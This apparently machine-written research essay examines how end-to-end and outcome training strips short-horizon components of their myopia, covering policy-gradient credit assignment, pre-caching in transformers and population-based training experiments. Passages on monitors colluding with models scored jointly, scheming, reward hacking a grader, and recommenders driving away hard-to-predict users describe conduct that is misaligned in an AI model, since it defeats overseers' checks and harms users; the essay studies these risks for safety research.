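# End-to-end training of composite AI systems and what it does to short-horizon components

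## Why short-horizon parts are used and how outcome training reaches them

A composite AI system consists of several components that pass outputs to one another, each with its own nominal task. For example, one might search a document store, another might condense the results, and a third might write the answer that the user reads. Developers can train each component separately on its own short task. End-to-end training instead updates several components together based on the whole system's result, so an early component can learn to do its own task slightly worse if this helps a later one succeed more often.

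Engineers usually call these "compound" AI systems, and the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) treats multi-agent systems and language-model pipelines as overlapping names for much the same thing. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) counts as components not only models but also algorithms that route requests and combine results, and tools such as databases. *Optimas* (2025), which presents a method for tuning these systems, formally defines such a system as a graph without loops, in which each component receives the outputs of the components that feed it and produces its own output according to its settings. The optimiser looks for the settings that maximise the average score that a user-chosen reward function gives the final output. This objective does not measure how well each component does its nominal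 job.

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing how each weight in a neural network affected the error, working from the last layer back to the first. It cannot run through most composite systems, because their components exchange text, search results or code. Developers who want to train an early component on the final result therefore need another method, such as reinforcement learning.

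### What a short horizon buys

Some researchers would rather not train the early components on the final result at all, partly for practical reasons. Ought, the research organisation behind the literature-review assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that outcome data for tasks like multi-decade forecasting is very costly to gather or does not exist. It proposed splitting long tasks into short ones that each make sense on their own. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could search for studies, ask whether each was a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate and judge each step without learning whether the iron helped.

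The other reason is safety. A component that gains nothing from later events has less reason to plan for them. It also has less reason to resist being retrained or switched off after its step is over, because it has not learned to pursue anything beyond that point.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers models that pursue whatever training happened to reinforce. A model that cared only about its score for a single action could hardly take over anything, since it could do too little in one action. A model set to monitor a copy of itself would probably report the copy's misconduct, because hiding it would not raise the monitor's score and might lower it. The essay defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can include actions from many transcripts. So if developers score a monitor and the model it watches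 on one joint result, the two belong to the same episode and the monitor loses its reason to report misconduct. Redwood is cautious about how much safety to expect here, and describes the arguments that collusion would be difficult as very fragile.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, asks whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose a company wants an AI that maximises its profit over the next year. Training on many year-long attempts would take far too long, so Carlsmith suggests that developers may instead build "Language Model Agents", which use trained models as components and in which no training signal depends very directly on whether the agent reaches its users' distant goals. Such an agent works towards next year's profit because someone wrote that goal into its instructions, whereas training a model on the profit itself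 would push its weights towards whatever brought profit in. Carlsmith thinks the component-built agent could still behave in schemer-like ways, but does not class it as a schemer. This distinction no longer holds if developers train the assembled agent on its results.

Short-horizon parts can still serve long projects. Carlsmith imagines a person who cannot work out how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but who can recognise a good next step. If that person scores each suggestion, an AI that optimises only for its latest score does best by suggesting steps that really lead to the goal. This depends on good steps being easier to check than to invent, and Carlsmith concedes that some tasks may be too hard even to check. Someone might also convert such an AI into a long-horizon optimiser without much trouble, or find that training on the long horizon directly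 works better.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) proposes another construction of this kind. When asked about a distant event, the model predicts what its own forecast will be at the next time step, and its reward is based on that later forecast. Only the last forecast is rewarded based on the event itself, so information about the far future passes back through the chain one step at a time.

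### Myopic training and myopic behaviour

"Short-sighted", or myopic, can describe a training method or a component's behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Myopic training updates a component only on the score of its own step, ignoring what happens later. Myopic behaviour means not giving up present score for later gain.

Carlsmith defines an "incentivized episode" as the period after an action within which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything later. Yet a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows could learn the goal of collecting as many as possible for all time. Both goals can earn the same reward within the window, so training does not directly favor the shorter-term one. It does penalize a model that gives up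 coins inside the window for coins outside it.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that whatever developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or one chat, is the unit over which training exerts pressure. The same applies to the steps of a composite system. A diagram may show the note-taking step ending when the note is finished, but whether the note-taker's incentives also end there depends only on how training assigns rewards.

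A score given immediately can still take long-term consequences into account. An overseer can reward a step now because it seems likely to produce good results in three years, and a model trained on such judgements might learn to aim for those results. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of approval, given before the results are known, keeps the safety benefits of myopic training.

### Reward, return and discount

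Reinforcement learning is training by score. The model under training, called the policy, meets a situation (the state) and takes an action. For a language model the action may be a single token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, or it may be a whole reply. The action earns a number, the reward, and leads to a new state. Since an action's worth often shows up only later, the learning algorithm credits each action with its return:

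Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and with γ at 1 it counts in full.

The policy gradient is a family of methods that turns returns into changes in the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic update, which for each action taken is:

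change in weights ∝ Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient (∇) of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return sets the size and sign of the move. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that only better-than-usual actions become more likely.

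This formula credits an early action with all the rewards that came after it, whether or not the action caused them, and the undeserved credit averages out over many runs. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called credit assignment, and this is a slow, noisy way of doing it. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its reinforcement-learning course, proves that rewards earned before an action should not reinforce it, because they were already settled when the policy acted and their contribution averages to zero. In a chain of components, the final result can therefore change the first component, but the first component's own score gives no reason to reinforce the last one.

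Setting γ to zero reduces the return to its first term, rₜ, so each action is trained only on its immediate reward and not on later ones. If the only reward comes at the end of the run, early steps then receive no signal, so a myopically trained component needs a local reward that scores its own output.

Language model training normally does not discount later rewards. Lambert reports that it sets the discount factor γ to 1, because developers care about the completed reply and not its separate tokens, and that algorithms without a second model to estimate each token's value give every token the same score. Redwood describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice. Under these conditions, when one run contains both a working note and a final answer, the note's tokens receive as much credit as the answer's.

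### A note-taker and an answerer

Suppose a system has two components. A note-taker reads a long document and writes a note, and an answerer sees only the note and answers a question. The note-taker can write note A, which earns a local score of 0.9 for accuracy and style and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, or note B, which scores 0.8 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. The developers give an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and add it to the note's local score with weight w.

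| Weight on outcome | Note A: 0.9 + 0.5w | Note B: 0.8 + 0.9w | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.025 | 1.025 | neither |
| 0.5 | 1.150 | 1.250 | B |
| 1 | 1.400 | 1.700 | B |

Note B's local score is 0.1 lower than note A's, but it raises the chance of success by 0.4, so its total score is higher when w exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. If the local score arrives at the first step and the answer's score at the second, w is the discount γ. When γ is 0, training is myopic and produces note A. When γ is above 0.25, training teaches the note-taker to give up immediate score for a later gain, which is non-myopic behaviour.

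If p is the note-taker's probability of writing B, and one adjustable weight sets p through a logistic curve, then the average policy-gradient update to that weight is proportional to p(1 − p)(0.4w − 0.1). At even odds, this expression equals −0.025 when w is 0 and +0.075 when w is 1. If the note-taker writes B only once in a hundred tries, the value at w = 1 drops to about 0.003. Outcome training can therefore take a long time to learn a behavior that the component almost never shows, even if that behavior is well rewarded.

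The 50% and 90% success rates are for one particular answerer. If its weights are frozen, only the note-taker adapts, but if both components train together, the answerer changes too. Suppose the answerer improves until it succeeds with note A 80% of the time. Note B's advantage then shrinks to 0.1, and the threshold for w rises from 0.25 to 1. Joint training can settle on different notes depending on which component learns faster.

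The arithmetic also gives the note-taker the same push towards B whatever the reason B works. B may repeat the figures that the answerer tends to misread, which is the kind of help the developers wanted. Or B may make the answerer sound more confident, and the grading program may score confident answers too highly. That would be reward hacking, a high score obtained in a way the designers did not want.

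### Outcome training as an attractor

Ought's 2022 essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between process supervision, which scores each step of the work, and outcome supervision, which scores only the final result. Its main prediction is that outcome supervision is an attractor, a state that systems drift into and seldom leave. The essay considers a system whose parts each have a meaning at first and whose overall performance is tracked by one metric. End-to-end training can almost always improve that metric, so somebody will eventually use it. Each update then changes the parts to suit the metric, regardless of what each part was supposed to mean, and after enough updates nobody can interpret a part by itself. For example, a note-taker's output may begin as a summary of a document and become whatever text makes the particular answerer it was trained with succeed.

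Ought's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It has three networks. The first maps observations to an internal state, the second maps a state and an action to the next state, and the third estimates a state's value and the likely next moves. Diagrams of the system label each network with the role its designers intended, so the second looks like a model of the game, but training does not require its states to correspond to board positions. Training adjusts all three networks jointly for high reward and consistency with one another, so the internal states need only be useful for choosing moves.

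Ought expected most systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based designs. Its example is WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web. A purely process-based version would train separate components to write search queries, extract passages and condense them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. WebGPT instead learned its querying strategy from ratings of the final answers, so its query-writing was trained on outcomes while the rest of the design stayed recognisable.

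Ought hoped that process-based systems, like outcome-based ones, might resist turning into the other kind. A system could require reasons for every change to itself and reject any change that blurred a component's role, even one that raised the score. Ought acknowledged that this pull toward process is much narrower than the pull toward outcomes. The history it recounts is also discouraging, because end-to-end systems in vision and language processing replaced more structured ones and far outperformed them. Experiments on mathematical reasoning have since compared the two kinds of supervision directly. The end-of-run rewards that are now standard for language models suggest that Ought was right about the pressure toward outcome-based training, at least within a single model.

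A reader who commented on Ought's essay questioned why the people who maintain a system would add a self-policing rule when they face strong pressure to optimise end-to-end. The commenter thought cost was more likely to keep parts separate. For example, a robot arm could use one network trained from camera image to motor command, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared description of objects. The second design may be much cheaper because many applications can split the cost of training the general networks. By this reasoning, a component keeps its meaning as long as many systems share it and nobody retrains it for just one of them. The commenter was unsure how this applies to general models that developers then fine-tune for a single use, as they do for many components.

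## A language model whose token positions are trained together

A single language model already has the structure of a composite system if each token position counts as a component. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, runs the same stack of layers at every token of its input and outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position. Each position's nominal job is to predict one token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and doesn't depend on any tokens after that one.

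The positions are connected, though, by an operation called attention. In each layer, attention copies information into the current position from the hidden states of earlier ones (the lists of numbers that the layers computed there). This copying is ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation can pass through it, unlike the text boundaries in most composite systems. If the model predicts badly at position 50, training also adjusts the computation at position 20 to make its hidden states more useful for position 50.

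Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating each position as if it had its own copy of the weights:

total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the expected loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights used at position i. The terms with j = i train a position on its own prediction, and the terms with j > i train it on later ones. A 64-token text has 64 own-prediction terms and 2,016 later-prediction terms, but the later-prediction terms have less influence than their number suggests. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, Wu and colleagues found that the own-prediction part of the gradient stayed larger than the later-prediction part throughout training.

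### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often predict a token several steps ahead from one hidden state, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token, because it will help at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones needed at later positions. In the note-taker example, pre-caching would be note B, and breadcrumbs would mean that the note with the best local score was also the best one for the answerer.

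To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used myopic training. The model runs forward as usual, and later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but a stop-gradient keeps the later positions' losses from changing how the earlier ones compute. Robot designers sometimes use stop-gradients between modules in the same way. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap is close to zero.

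A small gap shows that an ordinary model could do about as well without pre-caching, but a particular model may still pre-cache. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus, which is how much the model's present predictions would improve if it stopped preparing for future ones. They estimate it by training a fresh model that takes its past hidden states from a frozen ordinary model and can therefore use all its capacity to predict the next token.

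### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation pays. At step n the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip zₙ, which comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the flip is 0, the model only has to repeat its input. When the flip is 1, it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs. The sine of the current input is never useful at the current step, but a two-layer transformer can compute it in the first layer and store it, so that later positions can add up ten stored values in their second layer. Without the stored values, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

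| Probability p that the sines are needed | Loss ÷ p, myopic training | Loss ÷ p, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sines. In the top row, where p = 0.01, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but ordinary training still taught the model to compute it every time. Linear probes, simple readouts fitted to the hidden states, found the current sine after the first layer and the ten earlier ones after the second, as expected under the storing strategy.

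### How much preparation language needs

The result was much weaker on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not see earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02. The myopic model did better at the start of a text but fell behind as the context grew. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

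They also trained the same architecture to multiply. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Padding the numbers with zeros helped the ordinary model, which could use the extra positions for computation, but cut the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that, from 70 million upward, larger models also lost more from myopic training. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because they started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training and then trained on 64-token snippets. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same trend from informal runs between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and cautions against relying on it.

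Later experiments suggest that 0.12 is a low estimate of the benefit of pre-caching. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the difference came from something beyond simple syntax. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), the model compresses each sentence into vectors that it uses when processing later sentences. Blocking gradients through those vectors raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 29.8 to 35.0, an increase of about 0.16 in loss. The models and texts differ too much to establish a trend, but in every experiment, blocking gradients from later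 text raised the loss.

Rofin and colleagues also identify an effect that stop-gradients don't block, which they call circuit sharing. All positions use the same weights, so a feature learned because it helps at one position will tend to appear at others, where it may be useless for predicting the next token. They traced how a transformer trained on the board game Othello came to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, while the contribution of the direct next-token signal was indistinguishable from zero. Circuit sharing could also occur in any composite system whose components share a model.

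However, a readable future token is not necessarily a sign of pre-caching. In Gemma 2, an open Google model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later tokens, relative to the next one, contributed less to look-ahead than other features did. They take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain look-ahead, even though pre-caching clearly lowers the loss.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar mismatch with rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three open families, a probe could read the second line's rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models went back to the rhyming word in the first line instead of using the information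 at the line break.

The clearest sign that larger models now prepare for later tokens comes from filler tokens, such as a row of dots before an answer. Predicting the next dot takes almost no computation, so any useful computation at those positions is for later tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, and left open whether larger models would. By late 2025 some did. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics, without visible reasoning, from 45% to 51%. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), moving the stored states at filler positions from one problem to another in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 swapped the answers. These results do not show which stage of training taught the models to do this, so the ability cannot be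 credited to next-token training alone.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

So far the evidence concerns hidden states. Whether training also bends an early position's output, the probabilities it gives for the next token, is a separate matter, and forum arguments about "myopic" language models often ran the two together. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties:

- **Cognitive myopia** means not modelling the future at all. Language models lack it, because predicting a chess player's next move well requires some idea of the moves after it.
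- **Value or prediction myopia** means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Ordinary training does not produce this either, since gradients through attention reward accuracy over the whole sequence.
- **Consequence-blindness** means that the choice of output ignores the effects of that output. Training on existing human text does have this property, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

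A comment under the post gives a small model that shows how the last two differ. A shared network f turns an input x into an internal representation. One head, g₁, predicts z₁ from that representation, and another head, g₂, predicts z₂ from the representation and z₁. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not g₁'s prediction. If f has limited capacity, training will trade some accuracy on z₁ for better accuracy on z₂, but it does not push g₁ to make z₂ easier to predict.

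Suppose z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, z₂ is the eleventh, and g₂ is too small to work out the sequence alone. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, it could pass the ninth number, 34, to g₂ in the last digits, and g₂ would then only have to add 34 and 55. Training will not produce this, because the extra digits make g₁'s answer slightly wrong and g₂ never receives them.

The same holds for word probabilities. Say that in the training text a sentence continues with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that the text after "yes" is far easier to predict. If the model gives "yes" probability q, its expected loss is

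−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) + ½L(yes) + ½L(no)

where L is the loss on the text that follows each word. Half the examples contain "no" whatever the model predicts, so changing q does nothing to the last two terms, and the loss is lowest at q = ½. Pre-caching may leave the model with less capacity to estimate q well, but it gives no reason to lean towards "yes".

Teacher forcing means feeding the model the true earlier tokens during training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Nagarajan and Bachmann, 2024) stresses the difference between this and generation, where the model continues from its own output. The protection described here depends on teacher forcing, and it weakens as text written by language models enters the training data, because the data are then no longer independent of what such models do.

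A commenter on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* offered GPT-3's choice of "a" ahead of "tiger" as evidence of non-myopic output, because the choice requires some idea of the coming noun. The reply was that this still serves the present prediction, since guessing the noun makes the article easier to get right. By the post's definition, and by the one used here, non-myopic behaviour means giving up accuracy on the article to do better on the noun.

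### Reinforcement learning on sampled text

Reinforcement learning removes the protection because the model writes the early token itself and the rest of the text follows from it. In the "yes" and "no" example, suppose a grader gives 1 if the finished text passes, which happens 90% of the time after "yes" and 50% after "no". If the model writes "yes" with probability q, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The calculation is the same as for the note-taker, except that no local score counteracts the incentive to always write "yes".

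Stop-gradients in the attention layers would not make the early output myopic again. They block gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states, but the policy gradient still trains the early token on the final reward, because that reward is part of the token's return. Developers would have to exclude later rewards from that return.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that this should affect planning as well. They studied open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found internal features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that raised the probability of "an" before it. Planning several tokens ahead was rare, even in the largest model. One reason they propose is that under teacher forcing, a model that fails to plan for "an" is given the correct word anyway, whereas a model trained on its own samples must continue from its mistake.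 They did not test this explanation.

Behaviour alone may not reveal the difference. In the debate over the steering tests, one commenter imagined a reward computed at the end of each conversation, based on whether the model had said anything offensive. A model trained this way should avoid a harmless first word that tends to lead to an offensive ending, but so should a model merely told in its prompt that the assistant never offends, since it would be predicting what such an assistant says. The commenter thought that either both models should be called myopic or neither should. One of the authors replied that if a model is trained on whole completions and has no such prompt, its behaviour is more likely to reflect a real sacrifice of early accuracy.

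Another commenter doubted that myopia within a sentence has much to do with myopia over the timescales on which AI systems act. That is a reasonable objection to the GPT-2 experiments, which used 64 tokens at a time, but a weaker one to end-of-run rewards, where the same credit reaches back over an entire reply or over a summary that an agent wrote for its own later use.

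## Myopic learners selected by an outer loop

Developers can close both of the routes described so far by leaving later rewards out of a component's return and blocking gradients from later computation. A third route remains if they train several versions of a component and keep the ones that score best, because this selection can depend on results that were not used to train any of the versions.

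Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small test environments to see whether this happens. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for when an algorithm changes the mix of inputs it will later receive. Their running example is a news recommender that its designers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The designers want it to improve by learning what its users like, but it can also improve by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

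Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. The incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others, and a training rule that ignores how recommendations affect the later audience can hide it. Good behaviour doesn't show that an incentive is hidden, since the learner may be too small or too briefly trained to act on it. They therefore made their tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should pursue it.

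### A game against one's past self

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects without seeing what it did last time, and its reward depends on both actions.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gives ½ more reward than cooperating in either row, but it moves the learner to the worse row for the next step, which lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −½, so cooperating is the non-myopic choice. The designers want the learner to defect, because they are testing whether a learner meant to care only about the present actually does.

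The learner has a single weight, which sets its probability p of cooperating through a logistic curve. It trains with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, at a discount factor of zero. Its average reward per step is (p − 1)/2, so the slope of long-run reward with respect to the weight is ½p(1 − p). The expected training update is proportional to the negative of that slope, −½p(1 − p).

Carlsmith worried that this might not hold, because a learner in the good row gets more reward than it expected, and training might reinforce whatever policy took it there. But the learner was already in that row when it acted, so the effect of the extra reward on training averages out to zero, as in OpenAI's proof about rewards earned before an action. In the experiments, learners trained by plain REINFORCE almost never ended up cooperating.

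A second test used supervised learning. The learner predicts two numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance on the next step. Ordinary training passed this test too.

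### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then wrapped the same learners in an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the learners while each one trains by its own rule. They used population-based training, which works like this:

1. Start a population of learners with different random weights and learning rates, each in its own copy of the environment, and train each one for T steps. T is called the interval.
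2. Score every learner. In these tests the score was the learner's performance on the last step of the interval only.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).
4. Change all the hyperparameters slightly at random, and repeat.

Many tuning methods choose only the hyperparameters, so they influence the weights indirectly. Population-based training copies weights between learners many times in one run, so it can spread a behavior even while each learner's own training steadily weakens it.

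In the game, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time has an expected score of −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time has an expected score of −0.45. The frequent cooperator scores higher because it probably cooperated on the previous step, which put it in the good row of the payoff table. Selecting the top scorers to copy therefore tends to favor cooperators, even though no learner receives credit for later rewards.

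Both tests began to fail once Krueger and colleagues added the outer loop, and they failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals. Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation needed both a large enough population and a short enough interval. With the starting weights they used, about 1.4% of learners begin by cooperating at least 90% of the time. A population of 10 has about a 13% chance of containing at least one such learner, while a population of 1,000 contains about 14 on average. Shorter intervals leave less time for these learners' own training to push them towards defection before the next round of copying.

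It is surprising that cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, since the outer loop then sees no more of the future than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues begin an example with five learners that always cooperate, no inner training, and copying after every step. Learner 1 suddenly switches to defecting. Continuing their example, with ties going to the lowest-numbered learner, gives this sequence:

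| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copy made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, ½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, ½ | cooperate, 0 | 2 onto 1 |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |

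Defecting earns the top score for one step and spreads to a second learner. Then both defectors are stuck in environments they have spoiled, and copies of the cooperators replace them. By step 7 every learner scores 0 again.

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The outer loop may optimise over a longer period than the learners do, or it may exploit the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that policy produced earlier. For each mechanism, they looked for an algorithm that had only that property. To isolate the first, they replaced the copying step with a second REINFORCE process that adjusts the weights to raise total reward over the last T steps. Cooperating throughout lowers reward by ½ on every step and raises it by 1 on every step after the first, so the net gain is T/2 − 1, which is −½ when T is 1 and 4 when T is 10. The learners cooperated only when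 T was greater than 1, as this mechanism predicts.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

The experiment on the second mechanism used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount of zero, the estimate is the average reward that has followed the action. The learner acted at random 10% of the time.

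If both rows of the table were equally common before each action, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that has been cooperating usually cooperates from the good row, and one that has been defecting usually defects from the bad row. In the runs that kept cooperating, both estimates settled near −0.07. Given the reward table, about 7% of cooperations and about 57% of defections in those runs came after a defection. These figures imply that the learner cooperated about 86% of the time, which fits the three of the five runs plotted in the main results where it went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

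That ratio overstates how often the learner cooperates, since only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. Even those 10 depended on Krueger and colleagues giving the learner an invented memory of defecting and scoring −½, and fixing the starting state as "cooperated". Without this kind of start, the learner always came to defect. Some runs kept cooperating for 50,000 steps, but nobody has proved that cooperation would last forever.

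Economists have since found a related effect between separate players. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed independent Q-learners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and in pricing games. When one learner tries competing, it earns more at first, but the other soon competes too, and both then lower their estimates of what competing earns. Neither cooperates during this time, so their estimates for cooperating stay high and both return to it. Learners that update all their estimates at the same speed don't enter this cycle.

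*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that cooperation of this kind eventually breaks down if the learners keep exploring, although the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Its learners face an opponent instead of their own past, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a run of 50,000 steps is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

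A more capable agent might reach the same behaviour by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, imagines a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor will have refrained too. It would then be 9 better off than if both had pressed. A commenter on the post expected policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such cases, and expected some collusion only if developers also selected between whole policies. The toy results fit that expectation, but they come from learners with one or two adjustable numbers, which cannot reason about their predecessors.

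### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through the environments. With as many environments as learners, each learner moves on after every step and doesn't return until it has visited all the others. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an environment it has improved until after the next round.

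With swapping, a cooperating learner gives up ½ of its own score and adds 1 to the score of whichever learner arrives next. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating helps a rival. All of the Q-learning runs that used swapping passed, and behaviour in both tests came close to the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals between copying. With ten learners and copying after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because a population this small soon fills with copies of the same few learners, so the next arrival may be a copy of the learner that cooperated.

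Swapping failed in a simulation closer to a real product. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user type an article raised that type's interest in the article's topic, and user types that liked what they saw became more likely to come back. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, they compared 20 learners with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps.

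The audience and its interests shifted with or without copying, because the simulation made that inevitable. Copying made the shift larger, with accuracy rising faster and both user interests and the mix of users changing faster. A better recommender might change its audience more just by being better, so the learners were also compared at the same accuracy. The copied learners caused more shift than the others above 60% accuracy and less at low accuracy.

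Adding context swapping made no significant difference to the shift when copying was on, and mostly slowed learning when copying was off. Krueger and colleagues had not expected it to work here, because the environments start out identical but drift apart as the learners change them, so the right recommendation in one may be wrong in another. This is a serious limit of context swapping, because in most deployed systems the lasting effects that worry developers also make the environments differ.

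### Selection in current training

Population-based training has recently been applied to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight models by reinforcement learning. They periodically gave each model a validation test and restarted any that fell far enough behind from a stronger model's weights, with altered settings. On a set of logic puzzles, eight models trained separately averaged 75.4%, and the coordinated group averaged 77.6%. With badly chosen starting settings, the separate models averaged 40.9% and the coordinated group 76.4%. Copying weights without changing any settings reached 70.1%, so selection alone accounted for most of that improvement.

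These experiments measured accuracy and task completion, not short-sightedness, and no one seems to have directly repeated Krueger and colleagues' tests on language models. The incentive those tests studied is probably absent from these benchmarks, because the tasks are separate, so a model can't sacrifice one to make the next easier, and the ordinary reward already covers the whole of each run. The incentive would be present where something carries over between runs, such as a memory file, a shared codebase or an audience.

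Developers who train components only on local scores can also end up selecting for components that help later ones, if they choose between complete systems by their results. Suppose eight note-takers train only on their local score. Seven always write note A, which leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, and the eighth still writes note B in a fifth of cases. Its system answers correctly 58% of the time. On a test of 229 questions, the size of the validation set for the logic puzzles, chance moves each score by about 3 points, so the eighth system would usually come first. The developers would then ship the note-taker that helps the answerer most, even though they never gave any note-taker an outcome reward. Choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of a model) or hyperparameters has the same effect, as does searching for prompts that raise a final metric.

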